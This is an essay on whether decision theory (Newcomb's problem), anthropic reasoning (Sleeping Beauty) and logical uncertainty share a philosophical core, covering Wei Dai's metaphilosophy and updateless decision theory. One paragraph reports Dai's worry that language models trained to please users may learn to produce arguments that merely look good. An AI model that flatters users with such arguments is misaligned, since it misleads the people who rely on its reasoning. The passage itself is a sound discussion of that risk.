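# Do decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty share a common philosophical core?

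## Choice, self-location and uncertainty about mathematics

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a certain situation, for instance in a universe whose physical constants allow life. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, such as the result of a long calculation that nobody has done.

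Much of the work on decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty starts from the same textbook picture of a rational agent. The agent has a list of possible worlds, a probability for each, and a measure of how well each act would turn out in each world. When it learns something, it rules out the worlds that are inconsistent with what it learned and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Then it picks the act with the highest expected value, the average value of the act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This picture works well for insurance and card games, but it runs into trouble with Newcomb's problem, the Sleeping Beauty problem and uncertainty about the digits of pi.

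### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this puzzle in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone, or both. Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. If the predictor foresaw the agent taking only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it foresaw the agent taking both, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this. The payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are these:

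| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that, so taking both yields $1,000 more in either column. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so almost always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both almost always find it empty.

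Each argument has a theory behind it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that it performs that act. The weight on each state of the world S is the conditional probability P(S | A), the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. Let the predictor be right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Then the expected values are:

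- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) reports that many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this figure. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives expected payoffs of $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both.

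Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Robert Stalnaker suggested the key change in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They replaced P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional: if the agent were to do A, S would obtain. The agent's act has no influence on a prediction already made, so the probability that the million is there, call it q, is the same for both acts:

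- one box: q × $1,000,000
- both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The comparison does not depend on the value of q. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000, while fully expecting the opaque box to be empty.

People accept this, strange as it looks, because of cases such as one of Nozick's. A man knows that his father is either S, who died young of a hereditary disease, or T, who did not have the gene for it. If S is his father, he will die of the disease too. The gene also produces a bent for scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but suppose he takes up baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he is S's son. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. Two-boxers think that the choice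 of boxes likewise has no effect on what is in the opaque box.

One-boxers then have to explain how the boxes differ from the gene. Nozick thought the other side also had something to explain, because anyone who offers a clear case as a parallel to an unclear one must say why the second is less clear. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Neither argument has persuaded many people on the other side. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner with a solution, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and the rest cheated or rejected the set-up. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) report in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick returned to the problem yet again in 1993.

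Newcomb's problem can also arise without a superhuman predictor. Two prisoners who think alike, and know it, must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or betray him. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but each can expect the other to choose as he does. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis in 1979, observed that each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem.

Another way to approach Newcomb's problem is to evaluate policies rather than acts. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent might face, such as "take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it". The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value, judged before the agent observes anything. Newcomb's problem contains only one situation, so a policy there is a single choice, and Cooper and colleagues count one-boxing as *ex ante* optimal. An agent that could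 commit to a choice before the predictor made its prediction would commit to taking one box.

Causal decision theorists can accept part of this. They can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will cause the predictor to supply the million, but that taking one box is still irrational when the time comes to choose. This works only if the agent can form the disposition before the prediction is made. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist would have no reason at any later time to commit to one box. They judge policies by an evidential standard instead, under which one-boxing remains optimal.

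### The Sleeping Beauty problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows who it is and what time it is. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, described someone who doesn't know what day it is. On Sunday researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday whatever the result. If the coin lands heads, she then sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that returns her beliefs to their Sunday state and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

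Beauty could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails situations belong to the same possible world, so she could read a complete history of that world and still not know which of its two wakings she was living through. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. It can remain even when one knows every fact about the world. To represent it, they replace possible worlds with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one person and one time marked in them.

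The argument for one half starts from Sunday, when Beauty gave heads a probability of one half. She knew then that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she does, and she has no reason to change that probability.

The quick argument for one third is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow a toss of heads. Elga's more careful argument has two steps. First, suppose Beauty learns that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would look exactly alike to her, so she should give them equal probability. The two tails predicaments must therefore be equally probable before she learns anything. Second, suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. So her probability for heads should be one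 half, the probability that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday. This makes all three predicaments equally probable, and since the coin landed heads in only one of them, the probability of heads is one third.

Elga saw that Beauty's probability for heads therefore drops from one half to one third, which is odd because she receives no new information, suffers no mental lapse, and knows on Sunday that the drop is coming. He accepted this as a discovery about self-locating belief.

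As *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) recounts, Lewis held in his 2001 reply that only new relevant evidence can change a rational person's probabilities, and that Beauty has none. Her probability for heads therefore stays at one half, and splitting the other half equally gives one quarter each to tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday. If someone then tells her that it is Monday, she rules out tails-and-Tuesday, and her probability for heads rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4, or two thirds, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers avoid this by keeping heads at one half both before and after the news, but to do so they have to change the rule for conditional probability.

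Two general principles underlie these answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class, the group of observers one counts oneself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should weight each possible world by the number of observers in one's own situation it contains. If each of Beauty's wakings counts as an observer, SIA gives the heads world weight 1/2 × 1 and the tails world 1/2 × 2, so heads has probability 1/3. Under SSA, the number of wakings affects only how probability is divided within each world, not the weights of the worlds, so heads keeps probability 1/2. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes SIA as taking one's own existence as evidence and notes that Sleeping Beauty arguably counts in its favour.

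These principles also matter in cosmology. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow 2025) gives the example of the cosmological constant, a number in physics that is far smaller than some theories predict. One explanation is that there are many universes with different values, and that only those within a narrow range contain anybody to measure it. Judging that explanation requires knowing how observers in such a collection of universes should reason. With some plausible extensions, SIA, the thirder's method, has the alarming result that one should be certain the universe is infinite before making any astronomical observations.

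Barlow also proved a theorem that makes the disagreement easier to see. Take three principles:

- Given the result of the coin, Beauty should think herself equally likely to be in any waking that result produces.
- If she knows which day it is, she should agree about the coin with an outside observer who knows that she is awake on that day.
- Waking up should leave her probability for heads at one half.

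When the number of wakings depends on chance, no assignment of probabilities satisfies all three principles. Rejecting the third principle leaves 1/3 as the only possible answer, and keeping it requires rejecting the second. Every answer therefore conflicts with someone's intuitions, and the argument is about which principle to give up.

That argument is still going on. In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) argue against the answer of one half with a modified experiment in which, if the first coin lands heads, a second coin decides whether Beauty's single waking falls on Monday or Tuesday. A halfer should still say one half, since moving the waking by a day hardly seems relevant. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she can exclude only heads with a Tuesday waking, which had probability one quarter. That leaves one half for tails and one quarter for heads,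 so the probability of heads becomes one third. By symmetry, learning that it is Tuesday would also bring her to one third, so Button and colleagues argue that she should say one third before she learns the day. A follower of Lewis can avoid this conclusion by dividing the one half for tails between its two days, which leaves heads at one half on either day, but must then deny that excluding one outcome of the coins works in the ordinary way.

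Ackermans argues against Lewis's followers from their own principles. Ackermans imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both days, however the coin lands. In the dream she has no evidence about the coin, so she gives heads a probability of one half, part of which goes to heads-and-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can exclude heads-and-Tuesday, and her probability for heads falls below one half. If she spread her probability evenly over the four combinations of coin and day while dreaming, it falls to exactly one third. The obvious objection is that the original Beauty does not dream, and much of the paper is spent answering it.

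Halfers also continue to defend their answer. In *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains*, Tarłowski (2025) treats repeated wakings as a random process whose long-run frequencies are one third for each predicament. He argues that these frequencies cannot be applied to a single run of the experiment, as Elga's quick argument requires. This objection leaves the careful argument about Monday mostly unaffected. Schwarz (2025) gives a more interesting defence in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He finds that the forgetful Beauty's opinions would be most accurate on average if she revised her beliefs in a way that had her wake with one half, but he grants that her evidence on waking supports one third. If he is right, some of the disagreement comes from confusing what the evidence supports with what a person with a faulty memory should believe. Double halfers have a dispute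 of their own, and in *A double-halfer embarrassment* Ackermans (2025) answers Joel Pust about a version with a second coin toss on Tuesday. Thirders currently seem to have the stronger case about what the evidence supports, but neither side has produced an argument that the other feels obliged to accept.

### A far digit of pi

Schwarz presents Beauty as an agent who falls short of the Bayesian ideal only in her memory. He also lists certainty about all logical truths as part of that ideal. Everyone fails to meet that requirement, and this failure is much harder to isolate than a failure of memory.

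In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In ordinary logic, every statement implies every provable truth. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a reasoner who obeys the laws must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, the same reasoning applied to the denial forces the claim's probability to zero. The reasoner must be just as sure of every other theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this idealisation, in which a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, logical omniscience. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that standard Bayesian settings assume it.

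A laptop can quickly find the 87,653rd digit, but for any machine there are digits too far out to compute. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a particular one of those digits is a 7. Almost anyone would buy it for fifty cents and refuse it at five dollars. That behaviour makes sense if the probability is about one in ten, but not if the only permitted values are zero and one and the buyer cannot tell which applies. A reasoner with limited time needs the intermediate value to act at all. It should also be able to revise that value, moving from one in ten to one in five if it learns that the digit is odd.

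The same need arises in mathematics. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which concerns primes that differ by two. Standard probability theory can't be used to work out how far they should have raised it, because it doesn't allow for their initial uncertainty about the conjecture.

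The obvious repair is to apply the rule about implication only after somebody has proved the implication, and Ian Hacking proposed something similar in 1967. But this doesn't settle which probabilities to assign before then, and those are the ones the reasoner needs. One natural suggestion is to use how often similar claims are true, which gives the one in ten for pi. This works for digits but helps much less with a conjecture that has no obvious family of similar claims.

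A second difficulty is that the usual argument for obeying the laws of probability sets a standard too strict to be useful. The argument is that anyone who breaks these laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. But if the distant digit is in fact a 3, anyone who pays a dollar for the ticket on 7 is also certain to lose, in the sense that the ticket pays out in no consistent world. A bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the customer doesn't. By this standard, every reasoner who isn't omniscient is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, called logical induction, which requires only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner without limit.

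Possible worlds don't help with the digit. Someone unsure about a coin can imagine a world where it lands heads and another where it lands tails. Someone unsure about the digit has ten candidates, but nine of them correspond to no possible world. Beauty's difficulty was different, because her two tails wakings happened in the same world. In both cases a person can be uncertain without being uncertain about which possible world is actual, and the textbook picture can't represent that.

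### Separate literatures

For decades these problems were studied largely separately. The literature on Newcomb's problem grew out of Nozick's essay and the work of Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis and Brian Skyrms on the logic of conditionals and causes. Sleeping Beauty came from unpublished examples by Arnold Zuboff and from a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein on games with forgetful players. Physicists following Brandon Carter worried about observers in cosmology. I. J. Good, Leonard Savage and Hacking worked on logical uncertainty, and logicians and computer scientists took it up later.

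Some writers did connect these subjects. Newcomb himself suggested a version of his problem in which the predictor writes down an integer and the agent gets the million only if it is prime, and asked how a choice could make a number prime. Nozick, in Gardner's column, treated this as a puzzle about backward causation. Lewis, who wrote about both choice and self-location, asked what happens to decision theory if centred worlds replace ordinary ones, and answered "Not much." Elga thought Sleeping Beauty showed otherwise, though the new question he had in mind was about updating beliefs rather than choice. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed Newcomb-like choice, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty as separate items, though as parts of a single larger problem. By then Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy that was best according to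 its starting probabilities, and people who worked on it found that they needed all three subjects together.

These links may exist because choosing well, locating oneself and reasoning about unproved mathematics are aspects of one ability, which researchers would then have to study directly. There may also be a weaker explanation, such as a formal method that happens to be useful in all three areas.

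## The argument from linked problems to a single philosophical ability

The argument for studying one underlying ability, instead of waiting for specialists in each field to finish separately, runs as follows:

1. Nobody can solve the three problems one at a time, because a full answer to any of them depends on answers to the others.
2. The best explanation of this is that the problems have something in common.
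3. What they have in common is that solving them takes the ability to do philosophy.
4. Researchers should therefore study that ability directly.

The argument has no single owner. Different people believe different parts of it, sometimes for reasons unrelated to these three problems.

The opening premise, that the problems are linked, is natural for people who work on updateless decision theory, but it has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that researchers can't make progress on one problem without the others, is false. Garrabrant and colleagues worked out logical induction without solving Newcomb's problem, and Barlow's theorem concerns only what Sleeping Beauty should believe. The weak version, that a complete theory of one problem would have to include answers to the others, is more plausible, at least for decision theory, since an agent making a choice needs probabilities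 about where it is and about calculations it hasn't finished. Demski and Garrabrant also come close to the next premise, but they think the three problems share the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, which has no special connection to philosophy.

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed updateless decision theory, reaches metaphilosophy by a different route from the argument above. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical problems are and how reasoning about them works or should work. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023), he describes moving there from puzzles about probability, by way of decision theory. He had asked where probability theory comes from and answered "decision theory", then asked the same about decision theory and answered that it comes from philosophers doing philosophy. He writes that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy",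 meaning that anyone who began with any nontrivial problem that invites questions about its own foundations would end up there. His reasoning doesn't rely on the problems being inseparable, and he doesn't list logical uncertainty as one of the stages. If he is right, leading to metaphilosophy doesn't set decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty apart from other problems of this kind.

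Dai thinks metaphilosophy deserves far more attention, but mainly for practical reasons. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) begins with the worry that a powerful AI guided by mistaken philosophical ideas would waste most of the future's potential. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai writes that certain problems about values seem to need at least some breakthrough in metaphilosophy. Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with him for the research organisation Forethought covered whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. These reasons would hold even if Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty were unrelated.

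The last two premises have a closer match in AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which identifies philosophical reasoning with a set of cognitive algorithms that divide a subject into useful concepts. It recommends that researchers who want to make philosophy precise start by formalising these algorithms. However, the essay also says that physicists can ignore psychology because earlier philosophical work drew the boundaries of physics in the right place, which counts against the opening premise. If problems become separable once somebody has done the philosophy well, the links between choice, self-location and mathematics might only show that nobody has found the right boundaries yet.

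### What it would mean to solve metaphilosophy

One commenter on Dai's 2023 post suggested treating philosophy as a social process, which a good enough theory of society and psychology would explain. Dai replied that he mainly wanted to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work, just as decision theory concerns how people should decide. He said that humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy, and gave the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as an example. The example is awkward because a two-boxer could equally cite Dai's one-boxing as bad philosophy. A theory of good philosophical reasoning is supposed to help settle disputes like Newcomb's problem, so it can't start by assuming the answer to one of them.

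In his 2019 essay, Dai describes the ability in more detail. He starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions that are confusing or have no established method. He thinks it may be a fully general way of solving problems, though a painfully slow one. Because it is so slow, people do best to use it to develop methods. They used philosophy to work out how science should proceed, which was much more efficient than settling each scientific question by philosophical debate. Similarly, they use it to build decision theory instead of philosophising about every decision. Metaphilosophy uses philosophy to develop methods for philosophy itself.

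Dai also compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. It solves a problem if its output settles on the correct answer after a finite number of changes, but the user can never tell whether the current answer is final. Mathematicians can usually end a debate with a proof, whereas Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of argument would be enough for every philosophical question, and the history of the Sleeping Beauty problem fits this description rather well.

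Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating those already proposed, and changing how one does both in response to what one has heard. In the Sleeping Beauty literature, for example, Elga proposed an argument for one third and Lewis rejected it. Later writers, influenced by both papers, thought of versions with lucid dreams and second coins. The third activity is the hardest to study because it happens inside people's heads, so Dai doubts that training a machine only on what philosophers have written could capture philosophical ability.

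In the comments under the essay, Dai says that solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science. A commenter wondered how anyone could know they had succeeded, and suggested building several models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against human reasoning and each other. Dai thought this could easily miss an error, because there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet, and the models could fail on all of them.

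Another commenter suggested that philosophical confusion may just be how ordinary Bayesian updating feels when a surprise makes a reasoner less certain. If a coin lands tails after a thousand heads, for example, the reasoner becomes less certain about the coin and has reason to explore before betting again. The account works here because the reasoner already considered it possible that the coin sometimes lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem is different because philosophers disagree about whether the possibilities Beauty considers should be worlds or wakings.

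### Does a shared ability explain the links?

If solving the three problems depends on one general ability, people who are good at one should also be good at the other two, and at philosophy more widely, even after controlling for intelligence and technical training. Better philosophical methods should also bring progress on all three at about the same time. These predictions are hard to test without agreed answers to the problems. A survey might find that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem tend to be thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem, but it would show a correlation between opinions without measuring skill.

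A more basic problem is that a shared ability doesn't explain why the problems are linked. Number theory and geometry both take mathematical talent, yet mathematicians have solved many problems in each without touching the other. Philosophers presumably use the same ability on Newcomb's problem as on the philosophy of art, but no one thinks they must solve Newcomb's problem before they can answer questions about art. A common ability could explain why all three problems are hard, but not why an answer to one should depend on answers to the others.

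The AI researcher Connor Leahy made a related complaint in reply to Dai's 2023 post (collected in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*). He called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", because thinking hard enough about anything leads to it by definition, and added that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. Another commenter compared metaphilosophy to the simulation hypothesis, arguing that people can stretch such an idea to fit every possible observation, but then they can no longer use it to predict anything, and any practical conclusions they draw rely on a narrower version. A third participant wanted to collect interesting questions first and see later whether they formed a natural group.

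Dai answered several of Leahy's other points but not this one. He could fall back on his 2019 description of philosophy as dealing with questions that have no established method. That is narrower, but it makes a problem philosophical because of what people currently know, not because of anything in the problem. A commenter on the 2023 post made a similar point, describing philosophy as the subjects where people haven't agreed on what counts as success. On this view, a subject leaves philosophy once people agree, and the reasons why a subject is still there may be partly coincidental. Two problems therefore don't resemble each other just because people lack an established way to solve either of them.

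A defender of the argument could say that the ability is more specific, perhaps a skill at reasoning about situations that include the reasoner. This would at least explain why choice and self-location belong together and why the philosophy of art doesn't belong with them. But that would mostly be a claim about agents rather than about philosophy in general.

### Other explanations of the links

At least four other accounts could explain the links, and none of them gives a reason to study philosophical ability as such.

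The commenter who thought the boundaries of philosophy partly coincidental also recommended starting from a theory of agents rather than from metaphilosophy. With such a theory, researchers could model agents that reason about philosophical questions, such as an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Each model would answer a special case of Dai's question. If a missing theory of agents links the three problems, anyone who found it should be able to derive answers to all three. Even a partial theory should carry over from one problem to another, so one good enough to settle Newcomb's problem would also limit what Beauty may believe. This progress could happen without anyone becoming a better philosopher in general.

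The three puzzles may instead come from a false idealisation. The textbook agent stands outside the world and has unlimited time to think. An agent inside the world can be modelled by a predictor or woken twice in the same situation, and an agent with limited time is unsure of the digits of pi. If this is the whole explanation, restoring the idealisation should remove all three puzzles, and it does. An agent that nobody can predict or duplicate, that never loses its memory and that knows every theorem faces none of them.

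But the idealisation has several parts, so it should be possible to fix one problem and leave the others as they were. For example, a perfect mathematician can still wake up without knowing what day it is, and a slow calculator that has never been copied can still be unsure of a distant digit of pi. A shared false assumption could therefore explain why the textbook picture fails on all three problems, while giving little reason to expect a single replacement.

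One can believe in both the false idealisation and the missing theory. According to *We are confused about agency*, people who use the title phrase mean that the current paradigm, the maximisation of expected utility, is at fault, not that the study of agency lacks a paradigm. On this view, the idealisation explains what went wrong and a theory of agents would correct it. The remaining disagreement is about how much one theory could replace.

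The three problems might also be linked in the way that engineering and mathematics are. Engineers rely on mathematics to design bridges, but mathematicians can work without engineering, and the two are considered separate subjects. If the analogy holds, the dependence among the three problems should run mostly in one direction. Decision theorists would take their probabilities from a theory of self-location and logical uncertainty, which other people could complete without asking how the probabilities would be used.

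Dai's route to metaphilosophy assumed that probability theory comes from decision theory, and he cited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory. A commenter on the 2023 post thought this was where he went wrong, because decision theory is the more complicated subject. It has all the machinery of probability and adds utilities. The commenter said that one can check probabilities by imagining repeated bets, but only after deciding which mathematical model fits the experiment. By then the bets are unnecessary, because one can repeat the experiment and count how often each result occurs. The thread contains no answer from Dai.

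The commenter also has a point about the history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their gambles as given and derived only utilities from people's preferences. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, so he would have been a better example for Dai.

Counting works less well for the problems at issue here, though. Over many repetitions of the Sleeping Beauty experiment, heads comes up in half of the runs but in a third of the wakings, so counting doesn't help until someone decides whether to count runs or wakings. It works even less well for a digit of pi, because computing the same digit a thousand times gives the same answer every time. A frequency of one in ten can only come from counting other digits, and someone has to choose which ones.

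Making these choices is the hard part. If the right choice depends on what Beauty will do with her probability, then the theory of belief depends partly on the theory of choice, and the comparison with engineering fails. If it doesn't, the commenter's order is right and Dai took the steps in reverse. The Sleeping Beauty problem is therefore a better test of one-way dependence than asking which subject has more mathematics in it.

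A mundane explanation for the links is that the same people have worked on all three problems and borrowed one another's examples. Any puzzle with a coin toss becomes a puzzle about logical uncertainty if the coin is replaced with a digit of pi, and anyone who does this often enough will start to see connections everywhere. If so, the links should be common among people who read each other and rare elsewhere, and they should weaken when someone restates the problems with unfamiliar examples. The literatures stayed apart for decades, which somewhat supports this explanation. But Newcomb brought prime numbers into his own problem long before a circle of people began studying updateless choice, which counts against it.

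One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested testing Dai's interest in metaphilosophy in a similar way, by checking whether an outsider had reached the same idea under a different name. The participant tried Schmidhuber, who had also looked for the source of intellectual progress but located it in data compression rather than philosophy. One case proves very little, but looking for independent discovery is a sensible way to distinguish a real connection from a habit of one community.

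### Whether to study the ability directly

Even if the three problems do share a philosophical ability, it doesn't follow that studying it is the best way forward. The commenter who preferred a theory of agents pointed out that anyone trying to solve metaphilosophy needs a standard for judging philosophical answers, which is what metaphilosophy was supposed to provide. The commenter was content with an informal standard, that a good answer should seem intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. One objection in the thread was that intuitions vary, and that this is a large part of why philosophers don't converge. The circularity seems less serious. As another participant noted, programmers use early versions of a compiler, the software that translates code into a form a machine can run, to produce later ones. Philosophers could improve their standards in the same gradual way.

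It would be more damaging if there were no correct way to do philosophy, a possibility Leahy raised. Dai agreed that it was a real possibility and wished more people would study it. Another commenter suggested that starting probabilities and decision theories might be free parameters, like ultimate goals, so that two excellent reasoners could differ over Newcomb's problem without either making a mistake. A third thought Dai might be confusing uncertainty about a right answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel alike, but more investigation helps only with uncertainty.

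A commenter who sees philosophy as the analysis of concepts sketched how this could work for Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers may be identifying the most useful decision in the situation, while one-boxers identify the decision that the most useful general procedure would produce. Both would then be right about their own question. This is a reasonable start, but it probably doesn't end the dispute, because the two sides would still disagree about which question is about rationality.

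Others in the discussion thought philosophical ability might come without special effort. One expected almost any sufficiently intelligent mind to develop simple, widely useful concepts, so capable AIs would be unlikely to struggle with philosophy. Dai was doubtful about language models because he feared that training them to please users might reward arguments that merely look good, and that users who can't recognise good philosophy wouldn't notice.

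Leahy's main advice was to stop working in isolation. He thought humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking the results against reality. He expected building a company to clear up more of his philosophical confusion than thinking hard on his own, and compared this to physicists building particle accelerators to test their theories. Dai found this hard to make sense of, and asked which philosophical questions it would clarify and who had ever succeeded this way. Leahy replied that running a company, raising money and debating people had made him far less confused, including about his own values. He didn't name a philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way, so Dai's question remains fair.

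A different commenter had a better version of the idea, in which people learn rules of thumb in areas where they get feedback, then try them on abstract questions, where the rules sometimes work and often fail. The further philosophers go from where they learned the rules, the larger their errors are likely to be. Dai said this didn't match his experience. He couldn't see which rules had led him to anthropic reasoning and updateless choice, apart from a vague hope that computer science would be useful in philosophy, which was too general to explain the details. The commenter then offered the example of the Dutch book, which began with real betting and was later turned by philosophers into a general test of rationality.

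This example is stronger than the exchange suggests. The Dutch book argument works well for bets on coins and horses, but Garrabrant and colleagues had to weaken it before it was useful for a distant digit of pi. So the commenter seems right that philosophers borrow such rules and that the rules fail when applied too far from the cases they were made for. But people discovered this failure by trying to write the theory down and prove things about it, without needing to build a company. That kind of feedback is available for all three problems.

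## How updateless decision theory is built and what it takes for granted

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The procedure he proposed became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent doesn't revise its starting probabilities before it acts. Dai described it precisely enough that other people, and later he himself, could find faults in it.

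### Programs that contain the agent

Dai's agent has source code S. It receives an input X, a bit string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The problem is to say what S should be, so answering "run S" would be circular.

Dai begins with what follows if the program S, given input X, returns Y instead of some other output. Any program that calls S as a subroutine on X receives Y and acts on it. If other programs contain different code that always gives the same output as S, the choice of output also determines what they do, although no signal passes between them and the agent. Dai calls these the logical consequences of the choice. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, the prediction is one of these consequences, which is why an agent of this kind takes one box.

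The physical universe enters as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so its designer gives it a list of them, P1, P2 and so on. Each program has an execution history, which is a full record of what happens when it runs. A utility function, U, assigns a value to every combination of histories, one for each program on the list. When the agent receives X, it does the following:

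1. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on input X.
2. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the results.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts this in a formula. Write E for a combination of histories and M(X, Y, E) for its estimated probability. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is then

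EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every combination E. In the simplest case, how much the agent cares about events in one program doesn't depend on events in another. Its preferences then reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run. These are the starting probabilities.

### Where updating goes

Dai's procedure uses the input X only to identify which calls to S the agent is answering, and does not update on X as a textbook agent would. If a program never calls S on X, and nothing in it depends on the answer, it will run the same way whatever the agent returns. In the simple case, such a program adds the same amount to the total for every possible answer, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.

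Dai gives an example to show that an updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary way. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them out one at a time. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of colours drawn so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn.

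There are 252 equally likely orders of colours. In 126 of them the first ball is red, and in 56 of those the second is red too. S receives the history "red" only in those 126 orders, so its answer to that input affects the score only there. The best answer is 56/126, or 4/9. A textbook agent gets the same number by noticing that four of the nine remaining balls are red. The best complete policy scores about −7.98 on every order, compared with −10 for an agent that always answers one half.

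So the agent behaves as if it had updated, although it only looked for the answers with the best average over all the orders. The two methods agree here because the agent's answer in one case has no effect in the cases its evidence excludes.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) described a problem in which the answer does have such an effect. In Dai's version, which swaps the sides of the coin, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and learns that the coin landed heads. The predictor then asks for the money.

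| | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates gives tails a probability of zero once it has seen heads, so it compares losing nothing with losing $100 and keeps its money. Dai's agent still counts the tails outcome and pays, because its output on the input "heads" also determines what the predictor foresees if the coin lands tails.

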